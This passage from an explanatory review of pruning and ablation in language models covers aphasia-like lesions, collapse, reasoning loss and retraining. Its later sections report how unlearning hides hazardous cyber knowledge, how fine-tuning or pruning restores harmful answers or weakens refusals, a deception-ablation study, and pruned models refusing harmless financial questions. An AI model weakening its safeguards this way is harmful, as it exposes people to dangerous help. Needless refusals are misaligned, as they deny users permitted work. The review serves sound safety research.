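In a second experiment, the researchers left the model intact and added a vector to its residual stream. The vector was the average difference between the stream's activations on patients' transcripts and on those of healthy speakers. In the models tested both ways, adding the vector produced the intended type of aphasia in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, while the lesions did so in one of 139. An intact model has evidently learned something about how aphasic speech sounds and can imitate it. A damaged model may partly draw on the same knowledge when it produces aphasia-like text, so such text doesn't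 necessarily mean that the model has lost a language function.

### Matching individual patients

The best evidence that damaged models resemble people with aphasia comes from a narrower task, picture naming. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts images, with 278 patients who had named 175 pictures. The researchers multiplied weights in one of the language model's 40 layers by random factors rather than deleting parts. A classifier sorted each answer into one of seven categories, such as correct, related in meaning ("moth" for "butterfly"), similar in sound ("buttercup"), invented word, or no response.

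For 79.5% of the patients, at least one setting matched the person's counts in all seven categories, within the variation that people normally show when they take the test twice. For 97.8%, a setting matched at least six. The main exception was words similar only in sound, which the model produced much less often than the patients who make many such errors. This seems natural for a model that works with written tokens and doesn't pronounce anything.

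Yang and colleagues had many damaged models to choose from, with 4,000 settings and 50 random versions of each. They used simulated baselines to check that the matches depended on how the categories combine, not just on the range of each one. But similar error counts can have different causes, so the matches would be more convincing if the model matched to a patient also predicted that patient's errors on another test.

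The effects of depth also differ between studies. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, damage to LLaVA's late layers produced invented words, while *Artificial Aphasias* found invented words mostly after damage to the first half of a network. The type of damage may explain the difference. Zeroing a matrix in a late layer only removes its contribution, while applying random factors makes the layer output a wrong signal shortly before the final prediction.

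Damage to a language model can cause structured failures that depend on where the damage is, and clinical terms for the effects of brain injury help describe some of them. But there is no good evidence that models contain counterparts of the brain areas associated with Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia.

### Gradual decline or sudden collapse

Damage spread over many units usually causes a gradual decline. OLMo's Aphasia Quotient, for example, fell steadily as Wang and colleagues damaged more of the model. But damage to a few critical neurons can cause a sudden collapse. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) added noise to a model's input, ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed, and switched them off one at a time until perplexity had risen at least tenfold, which took between 3 and 28 neurons. In Llama-3.3-70B, switching off seven raised the perplexity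 on Wikipedia text from 5.4 to 3.9 million. Since the search stopped at the first tenfold rise, most of that increase probably came with the seventh neuron.

Qin and colleagues followed one answer through this process in a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. When asked for the capital of France, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 74% with one critical neuron off and 46% with two off. With three off, the probability was 0.0005%, and 30,697 other tokens ranked higher. The loss was 0.30, 0.78 and 12.2 respectively, so the jump isn't just an effect of the probability scale. They attribute it to losing the neurons together, but the same sequence would occur if the third neuron alone were crucial. Many of the critical neurons they found are in the down matrices of the MLPs, where super weights also occur.

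Greedy decoding can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose the right word has a logit of 6 and "the" has a logit of 4, and each step of damage narrows the gap by 0.5. The model still writes the right word after three steps, but after five it writes "the". This may be why many deletions seem to do nothing. Switching off one head at a time in Llama-2-13B-chat left its Cinderella story unchanged, word for word, for 1,305 of the 1,600 heads. In Qwen3.5-2B, the story stayed the same for only one of 336 heads, though a changed story is not necessarily a worse one.

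Both patterns can appear in the same model. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports what happened when more and more neurons were switched off in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an earlier model that describes pictures. At first, a score for how well its descriptions matched the pictures fell from 31 to 21 while perplexity stayed stable. Past a certain number of neurons, perplexity rose at least a thousandfold. After such collapses, the models in the study wrote only strings such as "and, and" or a repeated "Ä".

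The study's explanation is that a model's output becomes part of its input, so errors build up until the network can no longer correct them. This could explain the loops but probably not the jump in perplexity, because researchers normally measure perplexity on existing text, without feeding the model's own errors back into it. Losing the last of the neurons that support a massive activation might explain both.

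## Why do reasoning and long answers fail before multiple-choice tests?

A model gets a multiple-choice question right if it gives the correct option a higher probability than the other options. Suppose an intact model, asked for the capital of France, gives "Paris" a probability of 0.60 and "Rome", "Madrid" and "Berlin" 0.01 each. Damage then lowers "Paris" to 0.10 and raises "the" to 0.30. "Paris" is still more probable than the other options, so the multiple-choice score stays the same. But when the model writes its own answer by greedy decoding, it now starts with "the". This may be why OLMo-7B could still answer most multiple-choice questions after losing its super weights.

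The scoring method also affects which layers seem important. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on the same MMLU questions in several ways. When they compared the probabilities of the answer options, only the first few layers seemed to matter. When the models had to generate text until they reached an answer, removing a middle or deep layer also lowered scores substantially.

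### Right answers that drop a few places

In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B and tested it on factual questions in several languages. They kept only questions that the intact model had answered correctly both in its own words and as multiple choice. The pruned model still picked the right option but no longer produced the answer in its own words for 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali.

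In these cases, the first token of the right answer typically dropped from first to third or fourth in a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. Pruning lowered accuracy under greedy decoding from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with at least one right answer among ten random samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Wen and colleagues conclude that pruning often lowers an answer's rank without eliminating the answer.

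Having a right answer among ten samples doesn't make the model usable, because someone has to know which one is right. The grading was also strict. When asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned one wrote "the 15th century", which was counted as an error although it is only less precise. But smaller Qwen models also failed the multiple-choice version more often, which suggests that they really lost knowledge.

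A pruned model can also still produce whole correct solutions, but less often. In *ShortOPD*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed four of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the pruned model solved 49.0% in one attempt, but 91.2% at least once in 64 attempts. The intact model solved 88.1% in a single attempt. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, 64 attempts raised the pruned model's score only from 2.7% to 20.1%, compared with the intact model's 75.0%.

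### How errors accumulate

When a model writes a solution, each token becomes part of the input for the next. If every token has the same independent chance p of an error that spoils the solution, the chance that n tokens contain no such error is

P(no error) = (1 − p)^n

| Length of answer | 0.1% error per token | 1% error per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 99.9% | 99% |
| 300 tokens | 74% | 5% |
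| 3,000 tokens | 5% | practically 0 |

Damage that raises the per-token error rate from 0.1% to 1% lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point on a one-token answer, but by almost 70 points on a 300-token solution.

The formula can't be literally right. With an error rate of 0.1%, a model would complete a 10,000-token solution correctly about once in 22,000 attempts, yet intact reasoning models regularly solve problems that take that many tokens. One reason is that many errors are harmless. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that success depends on a small share of key tokens, perhaps a tenth, such as factual claims and logical steps. If only 30 of 300 tokens matter and each has a 1% error rate, the chance of success is 74%.

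Uneven error rates alone would not improve the chance of success. If those 30 tokens had a 10% error rate and the others none, the average would still be 1%, and the chance of success would be 4%. Arbuzov and colleagues also suggest that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text, but this is a hypothesis drawn from other studies, which they have not measured. The evidence that pruning damage is uneven is better. In *ReCal*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) pruned neurons from Qwen3-8B and compared its predictions with the original's, token by token. The worst-hit fifth of the tokens accounted for about 82% of the total KL divergence.

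Errors also make further errors more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes.

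Reasoning models can also check their work and backtrack, which the formula rules out. Pruning weakens this ability. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used ShortGPT's method to remove one layer from s1.1-7B, a small reasoning model. On AIME problems, the number of times it verified a result fell from 2.2 to 0.9 per answer, and the number of times it backtracked fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

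Wang and colleagues also pruned Qwen3-8B. Its MMLU score declined gradually as they removed layers, but its AIME score was near zero once a tenth of the layers were gone. The model normally scores higher when it can reason for longer, but with two or three layers removed, its scores levelled off even when it could use more tokens. The researchers counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least ten times. The share of looping answers rose from 10% in the intact model to 40% with one layer removed and 100% with two.

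Changing the sampling settings did not solve the problem. With one layer missing, a strong repetition penalty cut Qwen3-8B's AIME accuracy from 47.8% to 12.2%, perhaps because a mathematical argument has to repeat its symbols and numbers.

### Removing one layer at a time

Some deletions destroy a skill that a long answer needs at many points, so the accumulation of small, scattered mistakes doesn't fully explain why long answers fail. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* describes experiments on the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The researchers removed each layer in turn, mostly skipping the first, and tested the models on GSM8K, HumanEval+ (a stricter version of HumanEval) and the XSUM summaries.

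Performance in mathematics and programming dropped sharply at different layers depending on the model and task, while summaries stayed about as good unless the deletion damaged the model's text in general. Early layers were often dispensable in Qwen, as were some deep layers in Llama. Removing deeper layers of Qwen or middle layers of Llama led to frequent arithmetic mistakes.

These failures often occurred in fluent text. One pruned model correctly worked out that a farmer had 32 chickens each laying six eggs a day, then got both products wrong, writing that 32 × 6 = 364 and 364 × 7 = 2448. Mistral without layer 24 had the opposite problem. It kept rambling after giving a valid answer, so repetition measures rose sharply while its task scores held up.

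To separate arithmetic from long generation, the researchers used 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, each with a one-digit answer, and checked only the first token. Llama's accuracy still fell substantially when they removed layers near the middle, and this drop could not have come from a mistake earlier in the answer. Removing layer 23 of Qwen greatly increased the number of unbalanced brackets in its code, and a single unbalanced bracket stops a program from running.

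So answer length is only part of the explanation, and an older experiment supports this. When Gromov and colleagues had Llama-2-70B write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, its accuracy stayed roughly flat as they removed layers, as it had without the reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K fell as soon as they removed any layers, but so did accuracy on HellaSwag, which is multiple choice. However, writing out the reasoning had already lowered the intact model's MMLU score from about 69% to 43%, so it had less accuracy to lose.

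### Healing

In 2024, Gromov and colleagues briefly retrained their pruned models, a step called healing, using QLoRA, which stores the existing weights at 4-bit precision, keeps them fixed and trains small added matrices. They used 164 or 328 million tokens of ordinary web text, little enough for a single graphics processor. Healing brought the prediction loss close to its original level and made the choice of layers less important. Removing the deepest layers but keeping the last one worked poorly without healing, but almost as well as their more careful method with it.

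*On the Limits of Layer Pruning* tests whether healing also restores written answers. The researchers removed about a quarter of the layers from four models. The intact version of each model then answered tens of thousands of prompts, and the pruned version trained on those answers with QLoRA. This worked better than training on the answers supplied with the prompts. With this method, Llama kept an average of 63% of its original score on written tasks, up from 32%. The table shows the percentage of its original score that each model kept after healing on the more varied of two prompt sets. MBPP+ is another programming test.

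| Model | Seven multiple-choice tests | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 85.9 | 25.9 | 38.9 | 29.8 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.3 | 75.8 | 63.4 | 39.0 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.5 | 32.9 | 28.3 | 39.8 | 86.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 82.1 | 39.5 | 50.9 | 71.5 | 6.6 |

These percentages make the multiple-choice results look better than they are, because a model that only guesses still keeps a good part of its score. On HellaSwag, Llama kept 83% of its original accuracy, but only about 70% of its margin over guessing. The gap between the two kinds of task is therefore smaller than it looks, though still large. Mistral's summarisation survived most single deletions but failed almost completely after the larger cut, even with healing, so single deletions are a poor guide to larger cuts.

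The researchers retrained all the weights of three pruned models on solutions to GSM8K's own training problems, which restored only part of the lost accuracy. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model, and Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. Mistral reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% for the intact model. A version of Mistral with seven layers removed instead of eight later reached 28.5% after general healing and reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, so a pruned Mistral can recover more than the first result suggested.

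Fine-tuning can also hide damage. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned reasoning models, verbatim loops almost disappeared, and s1.1-7B verified its results about as often as it had before pruning, but accuracy didn't recover. On one AIME problem, the pruned model had found the right prime number, 17, and then repeated one sentence about it endlessly. After fine-tuning, it confidently chose 11 and gave a wrong final answer.

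### Training on the pruned model's own mistakes

The methods so far train a pruned model to continue correct text, but in use it has to continue its own text, which may already contain errors. Zhang and colleagues addressed this with on-policy distillation. The pruned model writes an answer, the original model computes probabilities for every next token in that answer, and training moves the pruned model's probabilities towards them. They compared this with other methods on Qwen3-4B-Instruct after removing nine of its 36 layers, using the average score, on a scale of 0 to 100, across eight mathematics, programming and open-ended writing tasks.

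| Recovery method | Average | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intact model | 75.2 | 88.1 | 89.4 | 75.0 |
| pruned, no recovery | 5.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| training on reference answers | 21.2 | 25.9 | 9.4 | 26.8 |
| training on the intact model's answers | 28.6 | 32.8 | 12.2 | 29.9 |
| matching probabilities on reference answers | 30.5 | 29.3 | 9.6 | 29.3 |
| matching probabilities on its own answers | 48.5 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 43.9 |
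| the same, with three passes over the prompts | 55.4 | 72.7 | 55.2 | 54.3 |

Loops make this training inefficient. Once a text has repeated itself many times, the original model also predicts more repetition, so training has almost nothing to correct. Zhang and colleagues therefore shortened the answers while many of them looped and lengthened them later. Recovery also depended heavily on the training prompts. Without mathematics prompts, GSM8K accuracy reached only 8.0%, and without programming prompts, HumanEval accuracy reached only 0.6%.

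Reinforcement learning from the pruned model failed because the model produced too few correct answers to reward. After this training, a pruned Qwen3-8B averaged 62.3% on four multiple-choice tests but 7.7 out of 100 on the eight written tasks.

Jiang and colleagues removed about 25% of Qwen3-8B's parameters by deleting MLP neurons. When choosing which neurons to keep, they gave extra weight to the tokens that pruning harmed most. After training on the original model's answers and then on-policy distillation, the pruned model scored 48.5% on three years of AIME problems. The intact model scored 61.4%, and a model pruned without the extra weighting but retrained in much the same way scored 41.7%. The extra weighting made the model slightly worse at following instructions.

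Developers can also use far more data for healing. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes how NVIDIA cut a reasoning model to 56 layers, distilled the original into it on about 60 billion tokens, roughly 200 times what Gromov and colleagues used, and then trained it further. But more data does not guarantee full recovery. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning* found that Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, which lost half its layers and then trained on about 94 billion tokens, still did badly at one-digit arithmetic. NVIDIA released that version before the final training stages, so its results may understate what the whole process can achieve.

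### What to measure before calling a pruned model coherent

A pruned model can fail AIME and still be coherent, but perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy are not enough to establish that it is. A convincing evaluation would compare the pruned model with the intact one, under the same decoding settings, on

- prediction loss on ordinary text and KL divergence on the intact model's own long answers, with separate figures for the worst-hit tokens;
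- the same questions as multiple choice and as free answers, with one attempt per question;
- written mathematics, working programs and summaries, including some answers of several thousand tokens;
- the share of answers that loop or reach the length limit;
- one-token tests of basic skills such as arithmetic, to distinguish a lost skill from accumulated errors; and
- a sample of open-ended answers that a person has read.

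If the engineer has healed the model, some of the tasks should come from subjects that the healing data did not cover. Otherwise, good scores may show only that the model has relearned the subjects in that data.

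## What does deleting parts of a finished model do to its knowledge and safeguards?

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a model that refuses still has the knowledge, and people keep finding ways around the refusals. In principle, researchers could instead find the parts of a model that hold a dangerous capability and delete them, leaving a model that works for everything else. Then even someone who stole the weights would not get the capability.

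Deleting parts of a model to remove a capability works only under two conditions. First, the capability must be localised, meaning that it depends on a set of parts small enough to find and remove. If it is spread more widely than the deletion, some of it survives. Second, nothing else that users need can depend on the same parts, or the deletion will damage that too. Even if self-repair does not restore the capability at once, later training might rebuild it in the remaining parts.

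### How separate are the parts?

Even single facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. According to a Chinese news report on the research, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), 15 of the 18 facts tested each took between 44 and 273 neurons to remove. That is at most 0.06% of the about 460,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models studied.

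But a dangerous subject consists of many facts. WMDP-cyber, a public test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, has 1,987 questions. If each answer depended on its own 100 neurons, deleting them all would remove about 43% of the neurons in a model of this size. The sets surely overlap, so the real share would be smaller, but they probably also overlap with the neurons for harmless facts.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B illustrates the problem with the second condition. It adds the token "John" both when the subject is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting it to remove knowledge of hacking tools could also damage the model's knowledge of the Bible. In a post about models built with a removable part, Anthropic warns that some capabilities with both harmful and harmless uses may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method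 to separate them.

A model's ability to write harmful answers may be easier to separate from the rest of the model than the knowledge behind those answers. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) multiplied each weight by the gradient of the loss on harmful answers to estimate how much less probable those answers would become if the weight were zero. They then zeroed the weights that mattered most for harmful answers, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

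In models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the deletion removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in the smallest model. Harmful answers became much rarer, even under attacks that bypass refusals, while scores on general tests mostly held up. Deleting the next-ranked weights or random weights of similar size did not have the same effect. Deleting weights chosen with requests from one category, such as malware, also reduced harmful answers in others, such as hate speech.

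Both conditions come close to holding for harmful answering, but not for factual knowledge, which Orgad and colleagues could not separate from the model's other abilities using the same method. Models pruned to remove harmful answering could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks. Harmful answering was clearly separable mainly in models that had already gone through safety training, so that training seems to produce the separation.

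### What returns after retraining

The best-known experiment on relearning, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (January 2024), used models that were small even then. Lo, Cohen and Barez fine-tuned DistilBERT (66 million parameters), DistilGPT2 (82 million) and GPT-2 to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They ranked every neuron by how differently it responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the models on the same task.

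The table shows the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its answers that are right. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Model and neurons pruned | Before | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
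| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT regained almost all of its performance within two epochs of retraining. Before pruning, the neurons that responded most to place names were concentrated in the last layer. After retraining, they were most common two layers earlier in DistilBERT and one layer earlier in DistilGPT2, and were spread fairly evenly across GPT-2. This shift is partly to be expected, because pruning had removed most of the last-layer neurons that responded strongly to place names.

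The neurons that took over tended to be ones that already responded to related words. One neuron in DistilBERT originally responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" and came to respond to "Damascus" and "Maltese" as well. Lo and colleagues call such neurons "primed" for relearning but caution that this is only a tendency.

The experiment is weaker evidence about removing a single concept than its title suggests. DistilBERT's score on place names fell by 95%, but its score on all names fell by 96%, so deleting half of the neurons destroyed its performance on the whole task. In DistilGPT2, deleting random neurons did far more damage than deleting the chosen ones, so the ranking did not find the neurons the task most depended on. Retraining also used thousands of labelled place names and took two epochs, not much less than the three the models originally needed to learn the task. The experiment shows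 that a network can relearn a task after losing half its neurons, but not that traces of the old concept made relearning easier.

Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tried to reduce deception in DistilGPT2 through repeated deletion. He defined deception as giving a false answer when the prompt asks for one. In each of ten cycles, he used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into more interpretable "features", to find those that responded most to false statements. He removed up to 50 of them and then retrained the model on false statements only. The deception score dropped after every removal and recovered after every retraining, often to above its starting level. Meanwhile, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from about 41.5 to 56.5.

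Kapelko's experiment can't establish his conclusion that deception is entangled with the model's general language ability. He didn't run a control that removed random features instead. Most of the rise in perplexity came during retraining, and training any small model repeatedly on 1,000 false statements could make it worse at predicting Wikipedia. The deception score measures how strongly features respond to false statements, not how often the model makes them. Most importantly, a model with 82 million parameters isn't deceiving anyone when it writes a falsehood on request, so the study has almost no bearing on whether researchers could remove strategic deception from a capable model.

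The experiments by Orgad and colleagues are more informative because the models were up to 400 times larger and the deletion was much more selective. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the models' harmful answers, though some of the new answers had the form of harmful instructions but no usable content. The knowledge had mostly survived the deletion, as one would expect if the removed weights helped produce such answers and the facts were stored elsewhere.

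### Hidden and removed knowledge

In unlearning, the main alternative to deletion, developers train a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject while keeping its performance on other text. This changes the weights but doesn't remove any components, so the network keeps all the capacity that stored the knowledge. Developers usually test the model on the subject afterward and count a score near chance as success.

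A second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), examined public models that had been through unlearning of the material behind WMDP-cyber. On the usual form of the test, where the model picks A, B, C or D, some of them scored close to 25%, the same as guessing. It also compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. According to 凤凰网, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. A model that had forgotten the subject would rank the right answer first on about a quarter of those questions, or somewhat more if the wording gives some answers away.

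The researchers also found two patterns in how the unlearned models arrived at wrong answers. In some models, the right answer still formed in the middle layers, but later neurons suppressed it just before the output. In others, text about cybersecurity seemed to trigger a disruption in the model's computation. The methods that had looked most successful on the usual test produced the second pattern. A poor score on both tests therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed either, because a disrupted model can fail to use knowledge it still has. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

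Unlearned models can score no better than guessing on multiple-choice questions while still containing the answers. This gap between stored knowledge and output is wider than the one Wen and colleagues found in their pruned Qwen3-8B, which could still select the right option.

Retraining is another way to test whether a model has lost knowledge or still has it but doesn't show it. A model may relearn a subject only because the retraining data taught it the facts, so a better test retrains it on some facts and checks others that nobody could infer from them. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger ran such a test on unlearned models in 2024, according to 凤凰网, and accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining returned to 88% of its original level. Those facts must have been in the models all along. The same test would make the experiments on neuron pruning much easier to interpret.

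Two other recent sources agree that passing a standard test is weak evidence of forgetting. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which researchers recovered seemingly forgotten information by questioning the model differently. They recovered it in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites several studies in which a few steps of hostile fine-tuning defeated current unlearning methods, and proposes controlling what a model learns in the first place.

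Physical deletion has one advantage over unlearning, because nobody can switch a deleted neuron back on. But this doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is gone. If the deleted parts mainly helped to express the knowledge, as in the experiments by Orgad and colleagues, deleting them is another way of hiding it.

### Does pruning for efficiency weaken refusals?

Engineers mostly prune models to make them smaller or faster. They usually check the pruned model's accuracy, but may not notice if it has also become more willing to answer harmful requests.

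In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The intact models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts, while the pruned models refused 29% to 51%. Whether further training after pruning, called healing, restored the refusals depended on the training data.

These figures probably overstate the danger. Dhoka and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal only if one of 27 common refusal phrases appeared near the beginning, so a garbled answer counted as a failure to refuse. The pruned models were also badly damaged in general. They kept at most 7% of their original scores in mathematics and in function calling (writing correct commands for other software), so many of their answers to unsafe prompts may have been useless. When scores are measured relative to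 random guessing, safety was among the abilities the models retained best.

*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between a model refusing harmful requests and failing to give sensible answers. In a model that accepts images, safety declined as the researchers removed more weights, with a sharp change between 30% and 50% removed. At 50%, the model complied with fewer harmful requests, but largely because it had stopped producing sensible answers. An evaluation that counted only harmful answers would have shown an improvement. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) also found that removing weights (pruning) weakens safeguards in jumps, while rounding them to lower precision does so more gradually. The size of the effect depended on how the developers had aligned the model.

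Refusals can also weaken in a model that otherwise works well, which is more worrying. Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, studied nine mixture-of-experts models that ran only about two thirds of their usual experts for each token, a common way to save time. No expert is deleted, but each token loses the output of some. On harmful requests worded to discourage refusal, three models gave significantly more harmful answers:

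| Model | Rise in harmful answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 18.4 |
| OLMoE | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6.6 |

The MMLU scores of these three models fell by less than two points, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the change. Two human annotators confirmed the largest effect, although it was 13.6 points by their labels. Two other models, Moonlight and Qwen3, became safer.

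How each model weights its experts' outputs may explain part of the difference. All three affected models use the router's probabilities directly, so running fewer experts shrinks their combined output. None of the models that renormalise the probabilities became significantly less safe under these requests. But two other models that use the probabilities directly didn't either, so the weighting rule can't be the whole explanation.

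Most of the damage arose while the model was reading the request and writing its first few tokens. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues restored most of the refusals by running all the experts during that part and fewer afterwards. This kept at least 85% of the speed gain at the batch sizes for which they recommend it. Engineers can protect safeguards in a similar way when pruning. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) compares pruning methods on three models at a pruning ratio of 30%. A method that spared the parts involved in refusing kept refusal rates up to 50% higher than a standard method that used the same amount of computation.

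Findings differ on how concentrated safeguards are. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) cites evidence that a small number of neurons can carry much of a model's safety behaviour. In the image-reading model, however, the refusal rate was 32.5% after removing 30 components that had seemed critical for safety and 32.6% after removing random ones. Half the weights had already been removed before that test, which makes further damage hard to detect. The models and the methods for choosing components also differ, so both findings could be right.

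Accuracy scores can also miss changes outside a model's safeguards. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites earlier work on models with rounded weights, in which 5% to 13.6% of answers changed between right and wrong although overall accuracy fell by less than 2%, because new correct answers mostly offset new errors. Similarly, a model's overall refusal rate could stay about the same if it starts to refuse some harmless requests and stops refusing some harmful ones.

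### What partial removal is good for

Deleting a capability may still keep most people from using it, even if an expert can restore it. If that takes retraining, people who use the model through a company's website can't restore the capability unless the company lets them retrain the model. The protection is much weaker for a model with public weights, because one person can retrain it and share the result.

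Deletion can also strengthen existing safeguards. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports that removing weights associated with unsafe answers raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 55.7% to 93.2%. In experiments by Orgad and colleagues, pruned models went back to refusing even when an attack had forced them to begin with a harmful answer. When the researchers had also disabled refusal, the models often answered harmful requests with incoherent text but remained largely coherent on ordinary tasks.

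However, the pruned models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests, including ordinary questions about financial advice. Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends on how serious the danger is. A company might reasonably accept them to make help with weapons harder to get, but not to prevent rude jokes.

The relearning that lets a network recover a dangerous skill can also strengthen its safeguards. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko gradually removed the neurons that a model's safety behaviour depended on while training it to prefer safe answers, so that the behaviour spread over more of the network. In four models, this made the safeguards much harder to remove by pruning and reduced the success rate of some attacks by up to 90%, while largely preserving general abilities.

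We can judge a partial removal by comparing the data and computation needed to restore the capability with what it takes to teach it to a similar model that never had it. If restoring it takes as much, the deletion has achieved as much as any deletion can. If it takes a hundredth as much, most of the knowledge was still in the pruned model.

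## Can a model be trained so that a capability can be cut out?

Developers can try to keep a subject out of a model by filtering it out of the training data, but finding all the relevant text is hard. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that caught 98% of hazardous biology text, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless, and using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data. Filtering also gives a model one fixed set of capabilities, so a company that wanted to offer virology only to vetted laboratories would have to train two models.

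A developer can instead train one model on everything and control which weights learn each subject. Deleting the weights for one subject should then leave a model much like one trained on data with that subject filtered out.

### Routing updates to chosen weights

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a simple way to do this. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies each change by a mask that depends on the example:

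change in w = −(learning rate) · mask(w, example) · gradient of w

A mask of 1 leaves the update unchanged, and a mask of 0 stops this example from changing this weight. The mask applies only to the update, so the whole network can still take part in the prediction.

Suppose a tiny network has a core with weights c1 and c2 and a removable module with weights m1 and m2:

output = (c1 + m1) · x1 + (c2 + m2) · x2

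For ordinary text, x1 is 1 and x2 is 0. For virology text, x1 is 0 and x2 is 1. The right output is always 1, and all weights start at 0. Each step raises the relevant weights by half the remaining error.

Without routing, one virology example raises c2 and m2 to 0.5 each. The output is then correct, but deleting the module would leave half the output in place. If a mask blocks the update to c2, m2 rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and approaches 1. Because c2 stays at 0, deleting the module then removes virology completely.

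But ordinary text still trains both c1 and m1, so deleting the module also halves the output for ordinary text. The developer can prevent this by switching the module off while the network trains on ordinary text, so that c1 has to learn the whole task. The table shows the output after the module is deleted.

| Training | Ordinary text | Virology text |
|---|---|---|
| no routing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| virology updates only the module | 0.5 | 0 |
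| the same, with the module off for ordinary text | 1 | 0 |

Real networks don't have separate weights for each subject, and models also learn grammar from virology text. The largest experiment by Cloud and colleagues had much the same problem as the second row. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the perplexity on ordinary educational web text from about 19 to about 130, and the average loss rose more on ordinary text than on virology text.

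They then fine-tuned the damaged model for 32 steps on ordinary text and for 20 steps on two virology documents. This left perplexity 3% above its original level on ordinary text and 20% above on virology text. The deleted neurons therefore held something specific to virology, but deleting them had badly damaged the model before fine-tuning.

### Absorption

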